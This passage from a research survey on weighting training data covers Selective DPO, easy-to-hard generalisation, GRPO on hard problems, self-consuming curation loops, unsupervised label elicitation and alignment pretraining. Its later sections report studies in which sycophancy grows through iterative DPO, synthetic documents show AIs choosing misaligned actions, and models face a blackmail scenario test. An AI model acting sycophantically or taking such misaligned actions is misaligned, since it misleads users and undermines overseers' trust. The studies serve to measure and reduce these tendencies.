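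*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies gradient starvation to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Near a solution, the gradient in any direction is roughly the remaining error multiplied by the curvature of the loss. If the curvature is 100 times greater for grammatical patterns than for meaning, equal errors produce a gradient 100 times larger for grammar. The paper reports an empirical check of the difference in curvature, but the derivation holds only where the loss is close to quadratic.

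Simplicity bias can help. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied its strength in CLIP models, which match pictures with text. After fine-tuning, models with a stronger bias did better on images unlike the training data, while more complex models better resisted small changes designed to fool them. For text, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lowered the loss on held-out data by repeating the examples that a small model was slow to fit, the opposite of favouring easy ones.

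### The evidence for dropping hard examples

The best evidence for filtering out hard examples comes from Selective DPO, a method by Gao and colleagues. To score difficulty, they split the data into random halves and train a model on each half with DPO. They do this three times, producing six reference models. Each pair's score is its average DPO loss under the three models that weren't trained on it. The loss is close to 0 when a model confidently prefers the chosen response, 0.69 when it has no preference, and higher when it prefers the rejected one. A high score means that models trained on other pairs tend to contradict the label.

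The researchers trained on the easiest half of the UltraFeedback dataset, ordered from easy to hard. The table compares the results with ordinary DPO on all the data. The win rates are against older GPT-4 models, as judged by a GPT-4 model, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Measure (%) | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO |
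|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 30.4 | 14.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

Difficulty was a stable property of the pairs. Across 40 runs, with four models and different samples of the data, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order.

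Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. As evidence, they note that the useful share of the data rose with model size, from 64% to 81%. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse when the difficulty scores came from 3-billion-parameter models than when they came from models of its own size.

Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of examples in the researchers' carefully made dataset didn't help, but many of those labels could still have been wrong. If 30% were, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong, and the model would still have done badly. On UltraFeedback, the noisier of their two datasets, they reversed only the labels that the reward model ArmoRM scored as wrong, and win rates rose by 0.6 and 0.4 points. Obvious mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, but this test provides little evidence about errors that ArmoRM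 shares with the labels.

### What a shared bias would hide

The reference models learn from the same preferences that they later score. If raters chose longer responses too often, all six models could learn that habit and assign a high loss to pairs where raters correctly chose the shorter one. Averaging over three models reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias they share. A consistent order across runs doesn't rule out such a bias either, because every run learned from preferences in the same dataset.

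The judges might share the bias. ArmoRM, a reward model, was the judge for much of the analysis, including the experiments behind the 64% and 81% figures and the test with reversed labels. Reward models often favour long and heavily formatted responses, so a filter that pushed a model further toward such responses could look like an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. Adjusting for length reduces the gain from 16.4 to 12.0 points for Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 for Llama, so most of it remains. The adjustment doesn't correct for other preferences that the judge and the labels may share.

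Tests with fixed answers are less exposed to this problem, and their results are mixed. Selective DPO gave higher accuracy than ordinary DPO on school science questions for three of the four models tested. On GSM8K it gave lower accuracy for all four, though by only 0.8 points for one. Mistral's score fell partly because it often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the scoring program did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its score from 14.5% to 28.6%.

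The examples that Gao and colleagues print from their cleaner dataset suggest why the exact cutoff matters. Around the 60% mark, they found correctly labelled pairs on arithmetic and on translation from Japanese to Filipino, the kind of material that a strict cutoff removes.

Tone, a simple feature, seems to explain the extremes of the same ranking. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected responses are excited baby talk with giggles, while the chosen ones are plain, so a model can identify the chosen responses by tone alone. In one of the three hardest pairs, the chosen response has the excited tone and the rejected response is the single word "Yes". Gao and colleagues think this label is wrong, and dropping the pair was probably an improvement. But the filter would also drop a correctly labelled pair that went against the usual tone.

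Other research suggests a different explanation for the gains. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen response is the main influence on results, and that the rejected response matters much less. Some of the hardest pairs have poor chosen responses, so removing those pairs might help for that reason alone. A developer could test this by comparing the results of training on easy and hard pairs whose chosen responses are equally good.

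*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the ratings a language model had given the two responses in each pair, and trained on 5,000 pairs from each group. Pairs with similar ratings gave the worst results, which the paper attributes partly to DPO. With such pairs, DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, including the preferred one. The paper argues that these pairs can still be useful with a different training method. If so, permanently filtering them out discards evidence because of a flaw in the loss function.

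*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the hard pairs, those with a small difference between DPO's own rewards, $r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$, whereas Selective DPO keeps pairs with a large difference. The two methods calculate the rewards with different models, but their opposite selection rules are still a reason to test on each new dataset whether to favour easy or hard pairs.

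### From easy questions to hard ones

People and models find different things difficult. Questions that are easy for people are cheaper to label correctly, so developers have a practical reason to prefer them. The value of such data depends on *easy-to-hard generalisation*, which is how well a model trained on easy examples does on hard ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported encouraging results. They used four sets of questions, on science, mathematics and general knowledge, and seven measures of difficulty. Six reflected difficulty for people, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, and the seventh was based on the losses of smaller models. They compared accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and without training:

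$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

If an untrained model scored 50% on hard questions, one trained on hard data 60% and one trained on easy data 58%, the easy data would have recovered 80% of the gain from hard data. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of that gain. The training sets were tiny, with about ten examples in a prompt or 160 for methods that adjusted parameters.

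When Hase and colleagues assumed that hard examples cost twice as much to label as easy ones, spending the labelling budget on easy examples more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard questions. Training on easy data also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. For university-level science questions, prompts with eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, and those with third-grade questions recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues think that the easy examples mostly bring out knowledge the model already has, rather than teach it new skills. They could not rule out that the model had seen some test questions before. Their method also needs hard questions with known answers, so it cannot show what happens when nobody can label the hard cases.

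Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They estimated difficulty from the answers that thousands of language models had given to six public benchmarks, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$, chosen to fit the observed answers. The modelled probability of a correct answer is

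$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten bins of equal size. They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Training on one bin helped most on bins of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the bins got easier or harder. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin improved on nearby bins but did poorly on the harder half. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions than it was before fine-tuning. Transfer was better on GSM8K, but only for one of the two model families.

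The individual figures are noisy. A tenth of the smallest science benchmark, for example, is 117 questions, so the score on one bin has a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points. Kordi and colleagues also didn't train on mixtures of bins, which makes it hard to tell how much of the damage came from the difficulty gap and how much from fine-tuning on a small set. The general decline in scores as the difficulty gap widened is more convincing, because it appeared across models and datasets.

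They also found little relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. The strongest correlation with difficulty for models was 0.56, for answer length on one mathematics benchmark, where the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08. The next strongest was 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models.

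This may explain part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, since questions that people find easy probably include many that models find hard. It cannot explain all of it, because they got similar results with their model-based measure. They also compared wider groups, typically the easiest and hardest 30% by that measure, and they judged easy data against hard data, whereas Kordi and colleagues used the model without fine-tuning as their baseline.

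Weighting by school grade and weighting by the model's loss can therefore select very different data. Favouring data that is easy for people may reduce label errors while keeping hard examples for the model, whereas weighting by the model's loss removes those examples directly. Stress tests of such methods plant a misleading rule in the easy data. Neither study did this, so neither shows which rule a model would follow if two rules fitted all the easy examples.

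Training and test examples can also differ in ways other than difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained models on planning problems written as graphs, computer code or ordinary language. Although the problems had the same underlying structure, training on graphs or code alone did not reliably help models solve the versions in ordinary language.

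### Hard examples in reinforcement learning

In some kinds of reinforcement learning, easy examples are nearly useless once the model can solve them. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, this method samples a group of answers, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and subtracts the group's average from each reward. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the differences are all zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning from reward.

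For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers has mixed results with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, this is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 34% when $p$ is 0.95, and 8% when $p$ is 0.99. The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt that the model solves only 1% of the time is also nearly useless at first. As the model improves, that prompt becomes useful, while an easy prompt becomes less useful.

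Pikus and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each training problem in GSM8K from five attempts by the untrained model. They then trained on only 10% of the problems, selected in one of four ways. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on the test problems.

| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
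| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

For Qwen3-4B, 34.1% of training steps on the hardest problems had mixed results, compared with 3.7% on the easiest. Llama-3.1-8B started out much weaker, so it could still learn from even its easiest problems. Across models and selections, a higher share of mixed results was associated with larger gains.

The results are strong evidence against selecting the easiest problems. The hardest problems have a smaller advantage over a random sample, only about one point for Phi-4 and Llama. Pikus and colleagues also report that only the models trained on the hardest problems improved on a much harder competition, from 33.3% to 40.0%. That test had 15 questions, so the difference is one question.

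These findings are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues because the two training methods treat failure differently. In DPO, a pair that the model confidently ranks against the label has the largest effect on the update, even if the pair is beyond the model's capacity or the label is wrong. In GRPO, the reward contributes nothing to the update when the model never solves a problem. A program can also check GSM8K answers, so a hard problem there is much less likely to be mislabelled than a hard preference pair.

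A mixture may still be best for broad ability. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's predictions about them. Students trained only on very hard mathematics problems, or only on the easy ones in GSM8K, generally did worse than those trained on a varied mixture, although both kinds of problem could be useful.

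## Repeated selection by a reward model or by the model itself

The weightings described so far act on a fixed dataset. When a model produces its own training data, the examples selected in one round shape what the model produces in the next, so a preference with a negligible effect in a single round can determine the outcome after twenty rounds.

### Training on a model's own predictions

Pseudo-labelling is the simplest loop of this kind. A developer with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones trains a model on the labelled examples, has it predict labels for the rest, and then trains it on those predictions as if they were correct. Some versions give more weight to the model's most confident predictions.

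Suppose a network gives a wrong label a probability of 60%. If the developer uses the most likely label as the pseudo-label, the next round trains the network on the wrong label as if it were certain, which pushes its probability toward 100%. The correct label isn't in the data, so training on that example never corrects the error.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They hid most of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced them with the network's own probabilities, which they updated after each pass over the data. An extra term in the loss pushed each prediction toward a single class. The table shows the percentage of validation images that the network misclassified.

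| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both remedies | 13.7 | 6.9 |

Networks trained only on the labelled images had error rates of 43.6% and 19.3%. The comparison is rough because these figures come from test images and a slightly different training recipe. Still, pseudo-labels probably harmed the network that started with 500 labels and clearly helped the one that started with 4,000.

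Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which discourages extreme confidence. The other remedy gives more weight to verified labels. With 500 labels and batches of 100 images, an ordinary batch contains only about one labelled image, so Arazo and colleagues sampled the labelled images more often. But requiring 64 per batch was too many and raised the error from 13.7% to 19.4%.

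Without the remedies, the network became much more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on. The remedies were less reliable than the table suggests. With both in place, a different network still misclassified 29.5% of images. Adding dropout and more varied alterations of the images lowered that figure to 10.9%. The loss also included a term that pushed the network's predictions toward equal class shares, which was correct in these experiments because the classes were always equally common. A developer who doesn't know the true shares couldn't set such a term correctly.

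### How a small advantage compounds

Selection by people or reward models creates a similar loop. Popular image generators offer several versions of a picture and let the user pick one. The JourneyDB dataset, for example, consists of images that Midjourney users chose to enlarge, and later models can train on these images.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when developers repeat this. In each round, the current model $p_t$ produces $K$ candidates. A judge picks one, choosing candidate $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the reward. The next model fits the picks exactly, so its distribution is

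$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{r(x_j)}}\right]$$

The expectation is over the other $K-1$ candidates. It acts as a weight on $x$ and can never exceed $K$. When $K$ is large, the denominator is close to $K$ times the model's average of $e^{r}$, so the two factors of $K$ cancel:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

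Each round therefore multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales the result. After $t$ rounds the rewards have added up in the exponent:

$$p_t(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{t\,r}]}$$

This is the ideal result of RLHF with $b = t$, or equivalently with a penalty constant $\beta$ of $1/t$. Developers who only filter outputs and retrain on them can thus optimise a reward very strongly without choosing to.

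Suppose an erroneous response has a reward 0.2 higher than a correct one. In a direct comparison, the judge would pick the error 55% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. Errors start at 10% of responses, or odds of 1:9, and each round with many candidates multiplies the odds by $e^{0.2}$, about 1.22. With only two candidates, the share grows about half as fast at first:

| Rounds | Share of errors, many candidates | Share of errors, two candidates |
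|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 45% | 23% |
| 20 | 86% | 44% |
| 30 | 98% | 68% |

An audit after the first round would need a large sample to detect the change. With many candidates, errors become the majority after eleven rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the process cannot stop partway. Let $r_*$ be the highest reward that the starting model's responses can reach. For any number of candidates,

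$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The average on the left rises as long as responses differ in reward, but it cannot exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the variance must shrink to zero. If the starting model gives the top-scoring responses some probability, the loop ends with only those responses, in their original proportions. In the example, correct responses disappear even though the judge would have preferred them in 45% of direct comparisons.

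The researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and retrained it for ten rounds, each time generating 50,000 images and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward didn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the generated images grew increasingly unequal. A developer who retrains a generator on the outputs that a model is most confident about creates the same kind of loop.

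The theory assumes that the reward never changes and that each model reproduces its training data perfectly. It also covers only one model training on its own outputs. According to *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), there has been little analysis of how curation affects alignment when several models train on each other's outputs.

### What reference data guarantees

A common precaution is to mix in data from outside the loop. Suppose a share $c$ of each round's data is selected outputs, and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as human-made images or the starting model's outputs. Ferbach and colleagues show that the model stays close to the reference if $c$ is below $1/K$.

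The reason is that selection can multiply a response's probability by at most $K$ in one round. If the loop starts at the reference, no response's probability can ever exceed its reference probability multiplied by

$$\frac{1-c}{1-cK}$$

With four candidates and 10% selected data, this factor is 1.5, so an error that makes up 10% of the reference data cannot exceed 15% of outputs. But the guarantee weakens as selection gets stricter, requiring less than 25% selected data with four candidates and less than 6.25% with sixteen.

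Those limits account for the most extreme reward possible, and they are looser when the advantage is mild. In the example with many candidates, errors settle at 12.3% if half of each round's data come from the reference, and at 54% if only a tenth do. A small amount of reference data therefore prevents complete collapse but can still leave most responses wrong.

Reference data keep the model close to the reference, which may be wrong. If 10% of the reference responses contain an error that the reward favours, mixing in reference data can't bring the share of responses with that error below 10%. When the reference consists of the starting model's outputs, mixing them in preserves that model's mistakes. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of $e^{r}$ stays above its reference level whenever rewards vary, so some of the shift towards higher-reward outputs remains. In their experiment,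 when selected images made up a third of the data, the ten classes stayed about equally common while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### Alternating between conflicting rewards

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, propose a remedy that needs no outside data. Each time the pipeline picks an output, it uses one reward, $r_1$, with probability $q$ and a conflicting reward, $r_2$, otherwise. With many candidates, each round multiplies a response's probability by an average of its weights under the two rewards:

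$$\frac{p_{t+1}(x)}{p_t(x)} = q\,w_1(x) + (1-q)\,w_2(x), \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{e^{r_i(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_i}]}$$

This protects rare responses. Suppose $r_1$ favours responses of type A by $\Delta$, and $r_2$ favours type B by the same amount. If A has become rare, the average of $e^{r_1}$ is low, so A gets a large boost whenever the pipeline uses $r_1$. A recovers if $q e^{\Delta} + (1-q)e^{-\Delta}$ is greater than 1, which simplifies to

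$$q > \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

With $\Delta = 3$, both types survive if $q is between about 5% and 95%. With $\Delta = 0.2$, as in the earlier example, $q$ must be between 45% and 55%. Alternation therefore preserves both types over a wide range of $q$ when the two rewards disagree strongly, but when they disagree only slightly, it does so only if they have almost equal influence.

Falahati and colleagues prove more generally that A's share of outputs approaches $q$ as the two preferences become more distinct. They interpret this mixture as a bargaining solution, a compromise that weights each preference by how often the pipeline uses it.

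They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, with each reward favouring one class. With two equally frequent rewards, the output stayed as varied as a set of three equally common classes, and with five rewards, as varied as 5.4 classes. That is much better than collapse to a single class, but well short of the original ten. When $q$ was 0.3, the generator collapsed almost completely, although the theory, which assumes ideal training, predicts close to a 30:70 mixture for clearly distinct preferences.

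Alternating between reward models preserves competing answers whether or not they are correct. If one reward favours a true claim and the other a false one, and the pipeline uses them equally, about half the answers remain false. If both reward models have learned the same mistaken preference from their raters, such as favouring long answers, repeated selection strengthens that preference whichever reward is used. Alternation helps against entrenchment only if at least one reward favours the correct answer.

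### Imitation compared with selection

Training a model on its own outputs is not enough to amplify a tendency. In Ferbach and colleagues' formula, the selection weight is exactly 1 for every response when there is only one candidate, so an ideal model would never change.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found roughly this in language models. They gave each model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained each new generation on text written by the previous one. A language model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplification if the score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth generation or later.

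When the new models only imitated the text, traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs with free-form documents showed amplification. For chat responses, the researchers reran some of the amplifying cases with new random seeds after the first model. Optimism rose again in none of its ten reruns, and sycophancy in five of ten. Amplification usually made the text less coherent too, and one model ended up writing little besides lucky emojis.

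The results changed when Roe and colleagues used DPO, with the newest model's responses as the chosen ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. When each round continued from the previous model, traits reliably grew over a wide range of settings, often while the text stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented this growth. Only one combination of settings still amplified traits, and there the increase stopped after the second round.

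A likely reason is that DPO penalises movement away from a reference model. In these experiments, the reference was the model each round started from, so continuing from the latest model let many small permitted changes add up. Restarting would not help in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues describe, because the tilt is in the selected data and each new model reproduces that data exactly.

Each trait's score came from only 12 questions, and the training sets were small, so the results may not carry over to large-scale training. The DPO experiments also relied on the assumption that people always prefer the newest model's responses, so they show how such a preference would affect a model, but not whether users have it.

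### Choosing the labels that fit together best

A model can also choose labels according to how well they fit with one another. In *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a pretrained language model labels a set of claims as true or false without any human labels. ICM searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

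$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) \;-\; I(D)$$

Here $P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i})$ is the model's probability of label $y_i$ for example $x_i$, given all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled true, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Without $I(D)$, the algorithm could score well by giving every example the same label.

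The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the most likely label given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. Occasionally it also keeps a change that doesn't improve the score, but less often as the search goes on. It can also return to earlier examples and change their labels.

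Training on ICM's labels worked surprisingly well. A model trained on them judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for one trained on the correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the accuracies were 90.9% and 92.0%. In choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the model trained on ICM's labels was 68.0% accurate, compared with 65.5% for one trained on crowdworkers' labels.

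Wen and colleagues then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they may not reflect errors that it shares with the assistants.

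ICM resists some kinds of entrenchment. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the algorithm could correct them later. But when the researchers labelled the whole dataset at the start, either at random or with the model's first guesses, the search often got stuck.

ICM failed completely when the researchers chose a criterion the model had no reason to use. They created pairs of poems and arbitrarily counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. When asked only which poem was better, a 70-billion-parameter model with ICM did no better than chance. The model could surely recognise the word "sun", but it didn't judge poems by whether they mentioned it.

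More data would not fix this, because the gap between the scores grows with the number of examples. Suppose the model assigns each label 95% probability if the labels follow its own concept, and 85% if they follow the one the developer wants. Over 100 examples, the first set of labels scores about −5 before multiplying by $\alpha$, and the second about −16. With 1,000 examples, the gap is ten times larger. Checking for contradictions doesn't help either, since both sets of labels can be consistent.

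Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when a dataset contains a concept more prominent than the intended one. Instead of ICM, they used a method of similar accuracy that needs less compute, which repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels and asks it to label again. They also tested several methods that read a model's internal activations.

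One dataset contained public statements that varied independently in accuracy and political leaning. When the researchers asked which statements were accurate, the labels from the ICM substitute and nearly every other method matched political leaning better than accuracy. However, when they asked which comments in a dataset of online comments were sexually explicit, the substitute was the only method that clearly labelled them by explicitness, while the others mostly labelled them by toxicity.

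The pattern was similar on mathematics problems. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels to check against.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior and shows theoretically that such self-improvement methods succeed when this prior is close to the process that generated the data. ICM's good results on mathematics and misconceptions suggest that the models already had suitable concepts for those tasks.

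### The loop through people

In the loops described so far, the judge is either fixed or the model itself. A model may also change its users' views, and their later messages and ratings may then train the next version. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can lead a population to settle on false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, $n$ users and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy private observations. The AI system combines the users' beliefs, giving each a trust weight of $\lambda_1$, and reports the result. The users then combine this with their own observations, giving the report a weight of $\lambda_2$. The report partly consists of the users' own earlier beliefs, but they treat it as independent evidence and so count those beliefs again.

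Suppose each user's confidence rises by one unit. The AI system's confidence then rises by $n\lambda_1$, and each user gets back $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Lock-in occurs when

$$n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Above this threshold, confidence from the echo grows exponentially while confidence from new observations grows linearly, so later evidence has less and less influence. With 100 users, the threshold is a trust weight of 0.1 in each direction. A larger population doesn't automatically pass it, because people may give less weight to each member of a large group.

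Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the group has zero probability of converging to the true value. This result is weaker than it sounds, because an estimate that stops improving will almost never be exactly right, and the theorem sets no minimum size for the error. The group could be very close to the truth, though far too certain of its estimate.

They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on topics from an online debating forum. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, opinions that began in two opposing camps were almost identical after 200 rounds.

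The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts along the way. The simulations therefore illustrate convergence but do not test whether contrary evidence could have broken it. Copies of one language model may also agree more readily than people do.

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

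On the main measure, diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stronger result is that when the site switched to a new version of a model, the trend in diversity turned downward in all three cases with enough data. Other measures of diversity mostly agreed for two of these switches but gave mixed results for the third.

A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for the individual user, the date and several other factors. Diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, the p-value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold for significance.

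The causal argument is that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on the day of a version switch is probably related to the switch. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways. Users might raise a narrower range of topics because its answers are longer, more cautious or better at certain tasks, even if it has learned nothing from earlier users. The data therefore give some support to the idea that version changes reduce diversity, but much less to the idea that they do so through a loop involving people's beliefs.

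The study also measured what people wrote about, which is only indirectly related to what they believed and does not show whether they were right. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. They propose randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. A direct test of the loop would also need two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learned from recent users.

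## Weighting training data toward a written specification

A written specification stays the same while a model trains on its own outputs, so it could give developers a fixed standard outside the loops described above. But developers have to turn its wording into scores, revised answers or new documents, and they usually use a model for this because the volume is too large for people to handle.

### From wording to training data

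One way to weight training data toward a specification is to score responses against its text. In Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer under a principle picked at random from a constitution, and then revises the answer. A new model trains on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of responses, again under randomly picked principles, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) points out that the method never explicitly checks whether the chosen principle applies to the case.

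Developers can also have a model write articles and stories in which AIs follow the specification, and mix these into the training text. They often do this in *midtraining*, a shorter stage between pretraining on general text and post-training on conversations and tasks. Or they can remove existing documents in which AIs behave badly.

Unlike filtering, adding a fixed number of documents lets later evidence outweigh them, as in the example with 100 cases. But if a developer keeps the added documents at a fixed percentage of a growing dataset, their number grows with it, and later evidence never outweighs them.

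### Alignment pretraining

Alignment pretraining means choosing pretraining text to shape a model's later behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study of it in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one model on the ordinary text and another on text filtered by a blocklist, which removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs acted well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

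The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers had written thousands of documents around each article-based question, but none around the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
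| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples worked much better than filtering and used about a ninth as much text as the filter removed. The added documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model was trained on few examples of AIs in such situations. The filter removed every kind of discussion about AI, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing bad examples.

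The difference persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen aligned examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding a tenth as much synthetic text at the very end of base training worked nearly as well as adding it throughout. The training lowered average performance on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

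The textbook results show that the effect carries over to new topics, but the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, and each mixture had only one training run. After post-training, the model that had seen extra misaligned examples behaved better than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then received post-training on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, but no safety training.

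The three models ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, though with smaller gaps. On seven chat tests, including compliance with OpenAI's specification, training on the aligned and misaligned documents gave similar results on all but two. Training on the aligned documents gave better results on a blackmail scenario and worse results on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the models act with tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

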